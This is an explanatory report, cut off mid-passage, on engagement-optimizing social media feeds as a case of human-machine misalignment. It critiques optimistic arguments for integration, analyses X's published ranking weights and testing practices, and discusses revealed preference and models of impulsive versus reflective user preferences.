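# Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems as a Case of Integrated Human-Machine Misalignment

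## The claim that close integration makes machines benign

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Most people encounter one in the feed of a social media app, the column of posts they scroll through. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, a recommender system chooses and orders the posts using records of what this user and many others did when they saw similar ones.

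Suppose a woman opens a video app to find something to cook. She watches a recipe, then a clip of two chefs quarrelling over how to salt pasta water. Partly from irritation, she watches the quarrel to the end and types a reply. The app logs her viewing time and the reply, and by the next morning her feed has fewer recipes and more quarrels. The company had set the software to look for whatever would hold her attention, and the software estimated that quarrels would, though nobody at the company had decided that they were good for her.

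Recorded behaviour of this kind (clicks, replies, shares, viewing time) is called engagement. A company can count it within seconds but can hardly observe whether an evening of videos did a viewer any good. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what somebody actually wants. A misalignment is a gap between what a system optimizes and the interests of some party, so the word means little until one names the party. The feed on the bus may suit the company's advertising revenue very well and still be misaligned with its user, at least by the standard of her reflective preference, which is what she wants after consideration rather than what she does on impulse. Such a gap can arise without malice or malfunction. In the Preposterous Universe episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, the host describes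 the ordinary case, in which someone asks a computer for something and then realises that the request left out constraints nobody had thought to mention.

The woman and the app also form a loop, since her behaviour trains the feed and the feed shapes what she does next. Few machines are so closely bound up with their users. Some writers on the future of AI see such closeness as grounds for optimism. They fear a separate machine with its own ends and no stake in human life, and they argue that developing inside human life will tend to make machines serve human interests. This is the integration claim, though its best-known proponents hedge it a good deal.

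### Kurzweil, Altman and Agüera y Arcas

Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularized the idea of a technological "singularity", forecast in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). He applied the idea of merging to safety in a 2014 essay for Time, written in response to warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Kurzweil argued that AI was already "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands", unlike in films, where one or two groups fight for control of "the AI" or the AI fights everybody. He expected AI to enhance virtually everyone's mental capabilities within a decade, and he expected future conflicts, like present ones, to be between groups of people who all had the help of AI. "We are already a human-machine civilization," he wrote, and in 2017 he described humans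 and machines as "very deeply interwoven".

Closeness is only part of the essay's argument, however. Kurzweil's model for safety was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for research on recombinant DNA. He credited those guidelines with 39 years free of significant accidents. He wanted developers to define the mission of each AI program and build in safeguards against unauthorized use. He thought the most important step was to work on "our human governance and social institutions", and the line about a human-machine civilization comes directly after that. In context, the line makes a weaker claim than people usually take from it. It explains why institutions matter, since if AI is part of society, whatever keeps a society peaceful has to govern its AI as well.

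Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, favored integration because he feared conflict between people and machines. In *The Merge*, a blog post of December 2017, he argued that people will sooner or later build things smarter than themselves, and that two species fight when both want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species. The best case is therefore for them to become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". A merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or people might simply become close friends with a chatbot. Altman believed that the merge had begun some years earlier, and he cited consumer software as evidence: phones that tell people what to do and when, search engines that decide what they think, and social media feeds that determine how they feel.

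That evidence is hard to reconcile with the hope. Altman wrote that the algorithms behind these products optimize for what their creators tell them to, in ways that no human could work out. He reported becoming "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to resist, and in a footnote he predicted that "attention hacking" would be the sugar epidemic of his generation. By his own account, the merge was under way and he was angrier, unhappier and less able to concentrate than before. He wrote that everyone "should" want the caring team, but gave no reason to expect merging to produce it. He seems to have recognized this, since he ended with a call for worldwide coordination and wrote that humanity still had to find out what a successful merge looks like.

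The most developed version of the claim is biological. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, starts from symbiogenesis, the biologist Lynn Margulis's theory that mergers between different organisms played a key role in the evolution of cells. In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he argued that random mutation and natural selection are only half of how evolution works, and that the creative half is cooperation between things that join together. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had already listed a few "major evolutionary transitions", in which formerly independent entities combine into a larger one that can replicate only as a whole, divide the labour among themselves, and develop new ways to store and pass on information. Complex cells evolved from simpler ones in this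 way. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the online version of the final chapter of Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, proposes that AI is a further transition, a symbiosis of human and electronic partners.

Agüera y Arcas draws some of his support from an experiment that he and Manyika describe in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*. His team at Google filled a simulated "soup" with random strings, each 64 bytes long. Eight of the 256 possible byte values counted as instructions in a minimal programming language. The program repeatedly drew two strings at random, joined them, ran the result as code, cut it apart and returned the pieces. After a few million of these interactions, strings appeared that copied themselves. The result shows that combining random parts can produce working order, but it does not show whether the parts fare well,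 which is what matters for the integration claim.

The biological argument offers two reassurances. In the Antikythera chapter, Agüera y Arcas writes that AI systems depend on people, wheat, cows and human culture even more than humans do, and that they have no reason to scheme for anyone's food or rank. He thinks the fear that they will dominate us projects the status fights of apes onto a different kind of being. He also expects people to persist. In conversation with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton (Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *What Is Intelligence?*), he points out that bacteria did not vanish when complex cells appeared and that they gained new places to live, such as the guts of animals. But a species can persist and still fare badly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, makes a related point in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t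 Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He says chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by some definitions humans can't be called smarter, but this is "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on us.

Agüera y Arcas himself makes much of the case against an optimistic view of integration. He writes that "dependency is vulnerability" and gives the example of a nuclear weapon that destroys electronics from orbit, which would cause mass death in a modern city but would not affect a self-sufficient people in the Amazon. He cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argued that wheat domesticated farmers at least as much as they domesticated wheat, greatly harming individual health and freedom. He adds that nobody thinks battery chickens are big winners just because there are so many of them. He also concedes to Bratton that "aggressive symbioses",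 die-offs and collapses occur.

His most recent statement relies more on institutions, as Kurzweil had. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, again describe AI as deeply entangled with people, and then ask who will audit the systems that make decisions on hiring, sentencing and benefits. Their answer, "institutional alignment", would give AI systems defined roles comparable to those of judge, attorney and jury. It would also have public and private systems check each other, so that a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. They hold that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. Their proposal implies that entanglement alone is not enough to make AI benign.

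### Four ways integration could help

Without these additions, the integration claim needs a mechanism by which closeness leads to good conduct. The three authors' texts contain at least four, which this report calls correction, dependence, shared values and dispersal. None of the authors separates them, and the division and labels are used here for convenience. Each mechanism gives reason to expect something different of a social media feed.

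Correction means that people react to what a machine does and that their reactions steer it. Altman's 2017 post describes such a cycle, in which AIs affect people "and then we improve the AI". In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects society to make plenty of mistakes with far more powerful systems and to "learn and adapt quickly". If correction works in feeds, the gap between what users get and what they say they want should shrink over the years. A tap on "not interested", an answer to a survey or a deleted account should move the ranking, and a harm that became widely known should lead the company to change what the system optimizes. But people's reactions can constantly steer a machine in directions they would not choose. The woman on the bus typed her reply in annoyance, and the software counted it in favour of more quarrels. Correction works only if the right reactions count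 and somebody has both the power and the motive to change the objective.

The argument from dependence is that a machine, or its owner, prospers only if people do. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates it with a fable in which intelligent bees worry that humans will subjugate or eradicate them. In the essay, human activity does carry some risk of catastrophe for the bees, but they give it too much weight because they overlook pollination, which humans could not easily replace and so have reason to protect. A platform depends on its users in a comparable way, since without them it has nothing to sell to advertisers. If this argument is right, a feed that left people worse off should lose them, and usage and welfare should rise and fall together.

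Whether dependence protects the weaker partner depends on what the stronger one needs from it. A poultry farm needs hens that lay, and a platform needs users who come back. Neither needs them to be content, unless discontent interrupts the supply. A harm that leaves usage unchanged or raises it would therefore be evidence against the claim, because the company's dependence on its users gives it no reason to remove such a harm. Users also come to depend on the platform. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika write that when members join a larger whole, they lose the ability to survive and reproduce on their own. A user whose friends, customers and news are all on one app has not lost that much, but she will find it hard to leave, and the threat of leaving is one of the stronger corrections available to her. Tighter integration could therefore strengthen the safeguard that comes from the company's dependence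 on its users while weakening the one that comes from their ability to leave.

A third possibility is that machines absorb human values because they learn from human behaviour. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, an interview with Crockett (2025), Agüera y Arcas calls modern AI systems "very human, for good and for ill". He says developers got them to work by training them on large amounts of human language, not by having them play adversarial games with alien strategies. In the book he says that such models "are human intelligence". A feed also learns from people, but its log of viewing times records few of the reasons, second thoughts and regrets that language carries. If behaviour were enough to transmit values, a feed ranked by predicted engagement would closely resemble the one its users would choose on reflection, and they would seldom regret the time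 they spent on it.

Even for language models, Agüera y Arcas claims less than this argument requires. He asks whether being human-like makes AI aligned with humanity and answers "Yes and no", because he thinks people hold different values and a single correct alignment makes no sense. Users complain that a chatbot is too sycophantic and also that it is too aloof. A model that has learned human behaviour has also learned jealousy and possessiveness, and he thinks it needs to in order to understand the people it deals with. In the same interview, he says social media worries him and wonders whether human brains are well calibrated for it.

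Kurzweil's point about a billion hands is that dispersal makes machines safer. If no single party controls them, no single party's error or ambition can affect them all, and rivals keep each other in check. Altman likewise wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". But Kurzweil's figure counts users, and the power to set a machine's objective can stay concentrated even when its use is dispersed. A feed can run on a billion phones while one company writes the ranking score, the number that determines the order of items. If dispersal were working as a safeguard, users or outside developers would be able to choose among objectives, and competing apps would differ in what they optimize. If a decision in one office could change overnight what a large share of the public sees, that would suggest the safeguard was failing.

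### Why feeds are a test

Feeds satisfy the starting conditions of all four routes, at least in part. Users react all day long and the systems record it, the platforms live off their users, the software learns from human behaviour, and the product is in the hands of billions. They have also been running for years, so that their effects are open to measurement, which is true of hardly any of the systems that writers on merging with machines have in mind. If closeness were enough to make an optimizing machine serve the people it touches, one would expect to see it here. (How much so simple a machine can reveal about far more capable ones is disputed.)

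This test case comes from a proponent. In 2017 Altman used feeds to show that the merge had started, but in June 2025 he used them to illustrate failure. Social media feeds, he wrote, "are an example of misaligned AI". He said their algorithms are incredibly good at keeping people scrolling and clearly capture short-term preferences, but do so by exploiting something in the brain that "overrides your long-term preference". By misalignment he means a conflict with what users want over the long run. The site jasmi.news quotes a tweet that puts the idea more briefly: "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs". The writer there sees our failure to design feeds we are happy with as some reason for pessimism about aligning AI in general.

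Altman offers no measurements, and how often feeds override considered preferences is an empirical question. His remark does show a change in the argument. In the 2025 essay, he still expects people to merge with machines slowly, and some to choose to "plug in". Yet the passage about feeds belongs to a two-step plan in which developers first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and only then make superintelligence cheap and widespread. In that plan, wide distribution and social adaptation are safeguards for systems that are already aligned, not the means of aligning them. Altman also observes that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do great harm, which means that the large number of hands Kurzweil cites would multiply errors. Altman's public language has meanwhile moved away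 from merging. The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 post with a May 2026 tweet promising "tools to augment and elevate people".

Agüera y Arcas rejects the common fear of superintelligence largely because he denies that intelligence consists in maximizing a quantity. He argues that living things have several needs that they cannot trade against one another, and that no parameter of a living system can grow without bound. Food is good only until one is full, for example, and rest only until one is hungry. He concedes that if intelligence were the maximization of some measurable quantity, people who expect AI to cause human extinction would be right to worry. He also says that optimizing for any single quantity is incompatible with long-term survival in an interdependent world. A feed that orders posts by one engagement score does maximize a measurable quantity, even if its intelligence is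 modest. It is as closely integrated with people as any partner in the symbiosis he describes, yet it has the design he considers dangerous. His theory therefore gives no assurance that feeds are benign, and might even count as a warning against them.

Russell treats closeness as secondary to the objective. In a 2019 *New York Times* article excerpted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he wrote that machines have no objectives of their own and pursue the ones people give them. A more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve its objective, so whether it benefits people depends on whether that objective is really theirs. Better access to people therefore helps when the objective is right and makes matters worse when it is wrong. The woman on the bus would gain nothing from a feed that detected her irritation more accurately but still maximized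 viewing time.

In *Human Compatible*, his book of the same year, Russell considers the proposal that people merge with machines through brain implants to keep pace with them. He replies that if we need brain surgery just to survive a threat from our own technology, we have probably made a mistake earlier. In this brief argument he questions why anyone should have to merge, but he does not show that a merged person would fare badly. An advocate such as Altman could answer that humanity will not avoid the earlier mistake, since in his view someone will build superhuman AI regardless. The machine's objective is a more serious difficulty for that advocate, because an implant would give the machine more direct access to the person without changing that objective. Feeds already have fairly direct access through the phone, and Russell maintains in the same book that they use it to make their users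 more predictable, which would be a worse fault than a badly chosen proxy.

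## How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

Russell's test for any machine is whether its objective is really ours. A feed's objective is largely a short list of numbers that set how much each action a user might take on a post counts. Companies rarely publish these lists. The main exception is X, formerly Twitter, which released part of its ranking code in 2023 and far more in 2026, so most of the detail below comes from X. Meta, YouTube and TikTok reach more people but have disclosed less.

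Twitter's summary of its system, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), listed three stages: fetch promising tweets from several sources, rank them with a machine learning model, then apply filters. The order is still roughly the same. The summary omitted the arithmetic that turns predictions into a ranking and the logging of what the user does next, which supplies the data for later rankings.

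### Gathering candidates

X cannot score every post for every user, so it first selects a smaller set of posts to score. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) describes two main sources for this set. A program called Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. It converts the user's history into a list of numbers, u, and each post into a list of the same length, v, then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …). Phoenix keeps the posts with the highest totals, which are those the model associates most strongly with histories like the user's.

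*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted trace of the August 2026 code, reports that the pool holds a few thousand posts and that the user sees 35 of them. A post that retrieval misses cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored.

Before scoring posts, X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts containing words the user has muted, and posts from accounts the user has blocked. Muting and blocking are the user's strongest controls because they remove posts outright, whereas most other reactions only adjust a post's score.

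### From predictions to a score

The ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted its code from the language model Grok-1. It takes in the user's past actions as a sequence and estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like it, reply, repost it, follow its author, report it and so on. The May notes list fifteen such actions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code. None of them is a prediction that the user will be glad to have seen the post. A separate step then adds the predictions up:

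score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that in 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5. A simplified example with two posts uses only likes and replies. Post A is a photograph of a good dinner, which a user has a 0.10 chance of liking and a 0.01 chance of replying to. Post B says that nobody should ever salt pasta water, and the user has a 0.04 chance of liking it and a 0.05 chance of replying to it.

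A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185

B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.695

B scores much higher, although people are two and a half times as likely to like A. With these probabilities, A would rank first only if a reply had less than one and a half times the weight of a like. The sum also gives grateful and exasperated replies the same weight, unless another prediction distinguishes them.

NYU's CSMaP reported in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* that in the first version of the 2023 release, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author then responded to was worth 75. By August 2026, X had cut the ordinary reply weight to 5. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), a Russian report by Antipov (2026), lists most of the new values. The figure for viewing time comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

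| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Post B still scores higher than post A under these weights, 0.27 to 0.10. But if there is also a 1 in 200 chance that the user taps "not interested" on B, and no chance of it on A, B loses 0.216 and drops to 0.054, below A. A small probability of rejection can therefore outweigh a large lead in replies. This makes the button a working channel for correction, in the previous section's sense, provided annoyed users press it instead of typing a reply.

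People divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov writes that X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to explain the error. The report weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. On those figures, the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

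The positive weights, too, show what Twitter optimizes for only when combined with how common each action is. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page on the 2023 model, presents them as revealing this on their own. If users like posts ten times as often as they reply, a reply weight ten times the like weight makes the two actions contribute equally to scores on average. The higher reply weight still changes which posts rank highest, because it favours those that draw unusually many replies.

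X's formula now includes predicted viewing time. The 2023 formula apparently did not include any prediction that a user would pause on a tweet. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed that omission, arguing that rewarding such pauses amplifies trashy content people cannot help staring at. The weight on viewing time looks tiny, but if the model's output enters the formula in plain seconds, 125 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

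### From the score to the screen

X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so X can store the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes within three minutes. But a fifth post on the same subject also scores as high as it would have done alone, and X corrects for this afterwards. An author's top post keeps its full score. For each further post by that author, X multiplies the score by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already placed above it. The second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third about 44 percent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent, and another step spreads out posts that resemble each other.

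*A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes an exception for newcomers. X can lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. Without a rule like this, a new post might never get enough reactions for the model to learn that people like it.

A second round of filters then removes spam, gore and other material that breaks X's rules. X selects 50 posts to show 35, so that removals leave no gaps. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow face 26 extra checks. X adds advertisements last, and by default it may rearrange the ranked posts so that advertisements appear only beside content it classes as safe for brands, which means the order on the screen reflects advertisers' interests as well as predictions about the user.

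### Recording the response

The system logs what happens as the user scrolls, and this record completes the loop between user and feed. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) depicts the loop as a circle from behaviour to data, algorithm, exposure and back to behaviour.

At X, a user's behaviour affects the feed at two speeds. A new action can alter that user's feed within minutes, without any change to the model, because the model takes the user's history as input. Retraining is slower and affects everyone, because it adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the records of many users. If the woman from the previous section had been on X, her irritated reply would have been added to her own history and later used to train the model on how people react when they see chefs argue.

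These records show how people responded to the posts the feed showed them, but contain almost nothing about the posts it left out. If a model wrongly predicts that a user will ignore gardening posts, the feed will seldom show her any, and so will seldom collect the data that would correct the error.

### How companies choose the weights

People have to set the weights because the pipeline doesn't calculate them. In the notes to the 2023 model, Twitter's engineers wrote that they had first chosen weights that made each term contribute about equally on average, and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

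The standard method is a randomized test, in which the company splits users into two groups by chance and, for example, raises the reply weight for one of them. After some weeks, it compares how many people in each group still open the app and how long they spend on it. Because the groups were random, any difference too big to be luck is probably due to the new weight.

The more users a platform has, the smaller the effects it can detect when it tests a new weight. Suppose 60 percent of users return in a given week and a new weight would raise that share by 0.1 percentage points. With a million people in each test group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 points, so the gain is hard to tell from noise. With ten million, the standard error falls to about 0.02 points and the gain is clear. A large platform can therefore tune its weights to effects too small for any user to notice.

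Such tests add a second objective. The feed maximizes predicted replies, likes and time spent, but the company keeps whichever weights bring people back. The company depends on its users, but these tests bring that dependence into the design only as a measure of how many people return and how long they stay.

The tests can also miss how authors respond to a change. If a company changes the feed for one viewer in a hundred, authors have little reason to write differently, but a change for everybody might alter what they post. *Producer Engagement* analyses an experiment that increased the engagement some users received. Most hardly changed their behaviour, but some spent much more time on the platform and posted more. This suggests one commercial reason to reward replies, since a reply may bring back the person who receives it as well as occupy the person who writes it.

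X's reply weight shows how such a choice can go wrong. In August 2026, after researchers reported that X's feed favoured posts that provoke anger, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. He said X knew that people's angry replies were bringing them more of it, and in July had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts (quoted in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*). The change in the published code is smaller. It adds 15 to the base weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which quadruples the weight.

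According to *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026), Bier also claimed that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. There is a little independent evidence that the feed changed. *Twitter Thoughts For You* describes an AI model's repeat of an earlier count on the writer's own feed, in which accounts he followed supplied 37 percent of the first 300 items, up from 27 percent. But two counts of one person's feed cannot show whether the new weight caused the change, and a feed with more posts from accounts he followed is not necessarily less angry. X could run a randomized comparison to establish whether the new weight reduced ragebait.

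Companies also add signals other than engagement. Years ago, Facebook began surveying users about particular posts and trained models on the answers to push down posts that people would click on but dislike. X reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, but it is unclear how much the answers affect the ranking.

Another approach is to ignore engagement that a post solicits. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick's AI-assisted reading of the code from late 2026, describes labels for posts that push people to reply. According to X's description of the label, which Mick quotes, predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". If post B carried that label, its score under the August weights would fall from 0.27 to 0.02, and the photograph would rank above it. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

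He also tracked the penalty for "not interested", which went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72. The first two steps are increases of exactly ten percent, which looks like someone adjusting the penalty and watching the results. Over the same months, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to 79, although Mick presents the latest step as a harsher penalty for posts that bore people.

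### What the other platforms disclose

The other large platforms have described their methods mainly in research papers, which explain the design but omit the settings. YouTube has the longest record of such papers. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system that first retrieved a few hundred videos and then ranked them by expected watch time, because ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos that viewers abandoned. YouTube relied on live randomized tests for the final decision on whether a change was an improvement.

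Three years later, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) described a YouTube ranker that predicted both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. It combined the predictions by weighted multiplication, with weights that engineers tuned by hand, whereas X uses a sum. YouTube has also said that it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, trains a model to predict the ratings, and treats time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Of the signals these platforms have described, this is among the closest to asking people what they want, though viewers answer only after watching.

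In December 2021 the *New York Times* described an internal TikTok guide for employees that named retention and time spent as the measures to optimize. The guide included a simplified formula with the same structure as X's, but not the values used in it. The formula multiplies each prediction by a value and adds the results, with predictions for likes, comments, playing time and whether the video will play at all. *Monolith* (2022), a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, describes a recommender that keeps learning from user feedback while it is running, which would shorten the slower half of Lerman's circle.

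Meta publishes plain-language "system cards" that list the kinds of signals and predictions behind its feeds, but its research gives a better idea of where the technology is going. Older rankers relied on features that engineers designed by hand, such as how often a user had liked a given author. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai and colleagues (2024) instead treated a user's history as a sequence and trained a model to predict what came next, much as a language model predicts the next word. Their largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and improved metrics in live tests by 12.4 percent. In 2025 Google researchers described *PLUM*, a related method that adapts a pre-trained language model to recommend YouTube videos. X made a similar change and announced that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature".

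This move makes published code less informative. Anyone searching the 2023 code could find labels for whether an author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. When X released its new system in January 2026, Gregor Wiedemann argued in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that it was less transparent than it seemed, since any bias would now be inside the trained model. The August release partly addressed this objection. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the release, notes that X withheld the live model's trained parameters, the advertising auction and the way it builds each user's history. Wiedemann's objection therefore still applies to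 the model's predictions, though no longer to the weights that multiply them.

No public document appears to give the current weights for Meta, YouTube or TikTok. X's release doesn't include the results of the tests behind its choices, so an outsider can see that X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times in about four months, but not whether it did so because users were happier or because they stayed longer.

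## Why clicks are a poor measure of what people want

X's engineers can see data that outsiders cannot, such as how long people stay after each change to the ranking weights. But longer visits mean happier users only if people generally do what they want to do. A feed that ranks posts by engagement relies on this assumption, which economists call revealed preference.

The idea that choices reveal preferences goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in the 1930s. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes preferences under this approach as nothing more than a way of organizing the choices people make. On this view, a shopper who takes an apple when she could have had a pear for the same price prefers the apple, and there is no need to ask how she feels. Economists have often trusted people's choices over their stated preferences because what people say may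 be a poor guide to what they do.

People's choices show what is good for them only if several assumptions hold. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, an article on method in behavioural economics, lists the ones economists took for granted until the 1980s: people can rank any two options, their rankings are consistent and don't depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and their choices reveal those rankings. Behavioural research has since found that people's choices are inconsistent in systematic ways and vary with irrelevant context. For example, people tend to click on search results near the top even when a lower one answers the question better, because they stop looking early. Their clicks reflect the order of the list as well as their preferences.

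### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a general form of this difficulty. An inversion problem arises when the goal concerns a mental state but the data record only behaviour, so someone has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew measures how long sound takes to return, then uses a physical model of how temperature, pressure and salinity affect sound to convert those times into distances. Feed designers have data on behaviour but hardly any comparable model of how mental states produce it.

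The woman who watched two chefs quarrel over pasta water may have enjoyed the video, been annoyed by it, wanted to know who was right, or left it playing while she did something else. The viewing time is the same in each case, but the best video to show her next depends on the reason. More data would help the software predict whether she will watch another quarrel, but would not by itself show why she watched this one.

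The paper gives the example of an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner finishes any bag of Doritos in front of him, so he has always bought small ones. The pantry detects the empty bags and orders larger ones. It predicts what he will eat very accurately, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

X's score draws only on behaviour, so adding more behaviours to the formula or changing their weights cannot give it a direct measure of satisfaction. By contrast, software that looks for a route that is both short and fuel-efficient has data on both goals, and engineers have good methods for balancing them.

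Lerman argues that the errors are likely to be systematic. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour accurately will therefore learn more about people's impulses than about their judgment.

Some evidence of this comes from an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg et al. summarize. They found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after accounting for the user's interest in the content. In India they found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. Yet when they asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued the two groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more slowly, did not show the same bias. The two products differ in other ways too, but in a laboratory experiment,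 bias also seemed to increase when people had to choose quickly.

### A user with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) present a small mathematical model of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In the model, a company wants to make its users happy but can observe only how many posts they view. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the impulsive side may choose to view another before the reflective side can decide. The reflective side makes all other decisions, including whether to open the app, and it knows how strong the impulses are.

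Four numbers describe a visit:

- W is what the time spent on one post would be worth elsewhere.
- v is the average worth of a post while the user still wants more.
- q is the probability, after each post, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post sets off the impulsive side. The paper calls this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

On average she wants 1/(1−q) posts. Further posts are worth nothing to her, but impulse keeps her for another p/(1−p) of them. This gives two equations:

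posts viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

value to the user = (v−W)/(1−q) − W × p/(1−p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8. If she feels no impulse to keep viewing, she views five posts and gains 1 from each. Now suppose the company makes its posts more tempting but no better.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
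| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row a visit would be worth −4, so she stops opening the app. Before that, the company sees her view twice as many posts and, if it believes in revealed preference, concludes that she is enjoying herself more. It would also see her view ten posts if it had instead made the content interesting for longer (q = 0.9 and p = 0), but then her visit would be worth 10. The company cannot distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

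The table also shows that a company's dependence on its users can give them little protection. In this example, the company doesn't push p any higher because it needs her to come back. But viewing peaks exactly where the visit is worth nothing to her, so the company's dependence guarantees only that she is no worse off than without the app, and only if she foresees her own impulses. If she underestimated them, she might keep opening the app even though it left her worse off, and economists have documented self-control problems with social media.

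Some moreishness can be worthwhile, because posts that are hard to resist may also be good. If v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, the value of a visit rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls. The number of posts she views keeps rising until it reaches about 14.5, when she again gains nothing from the visit. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when impulse plays no part, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

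Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a nearly optimal guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad. A company could look for signs that its own content is different, such as people being less satisfied after long sessions, or a change that makes visits longer while fewer people choose to visit.

The model shows that good intentions are not enough, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is on any real platform. It also assumes that the reflective side's valuation is the user's true one. An experiment by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, suggests that the impulsive side's preferences deserve some weight too. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and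 trained one model to predict each answer. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and most received a recommendation that one of the two models chose from the other ten.

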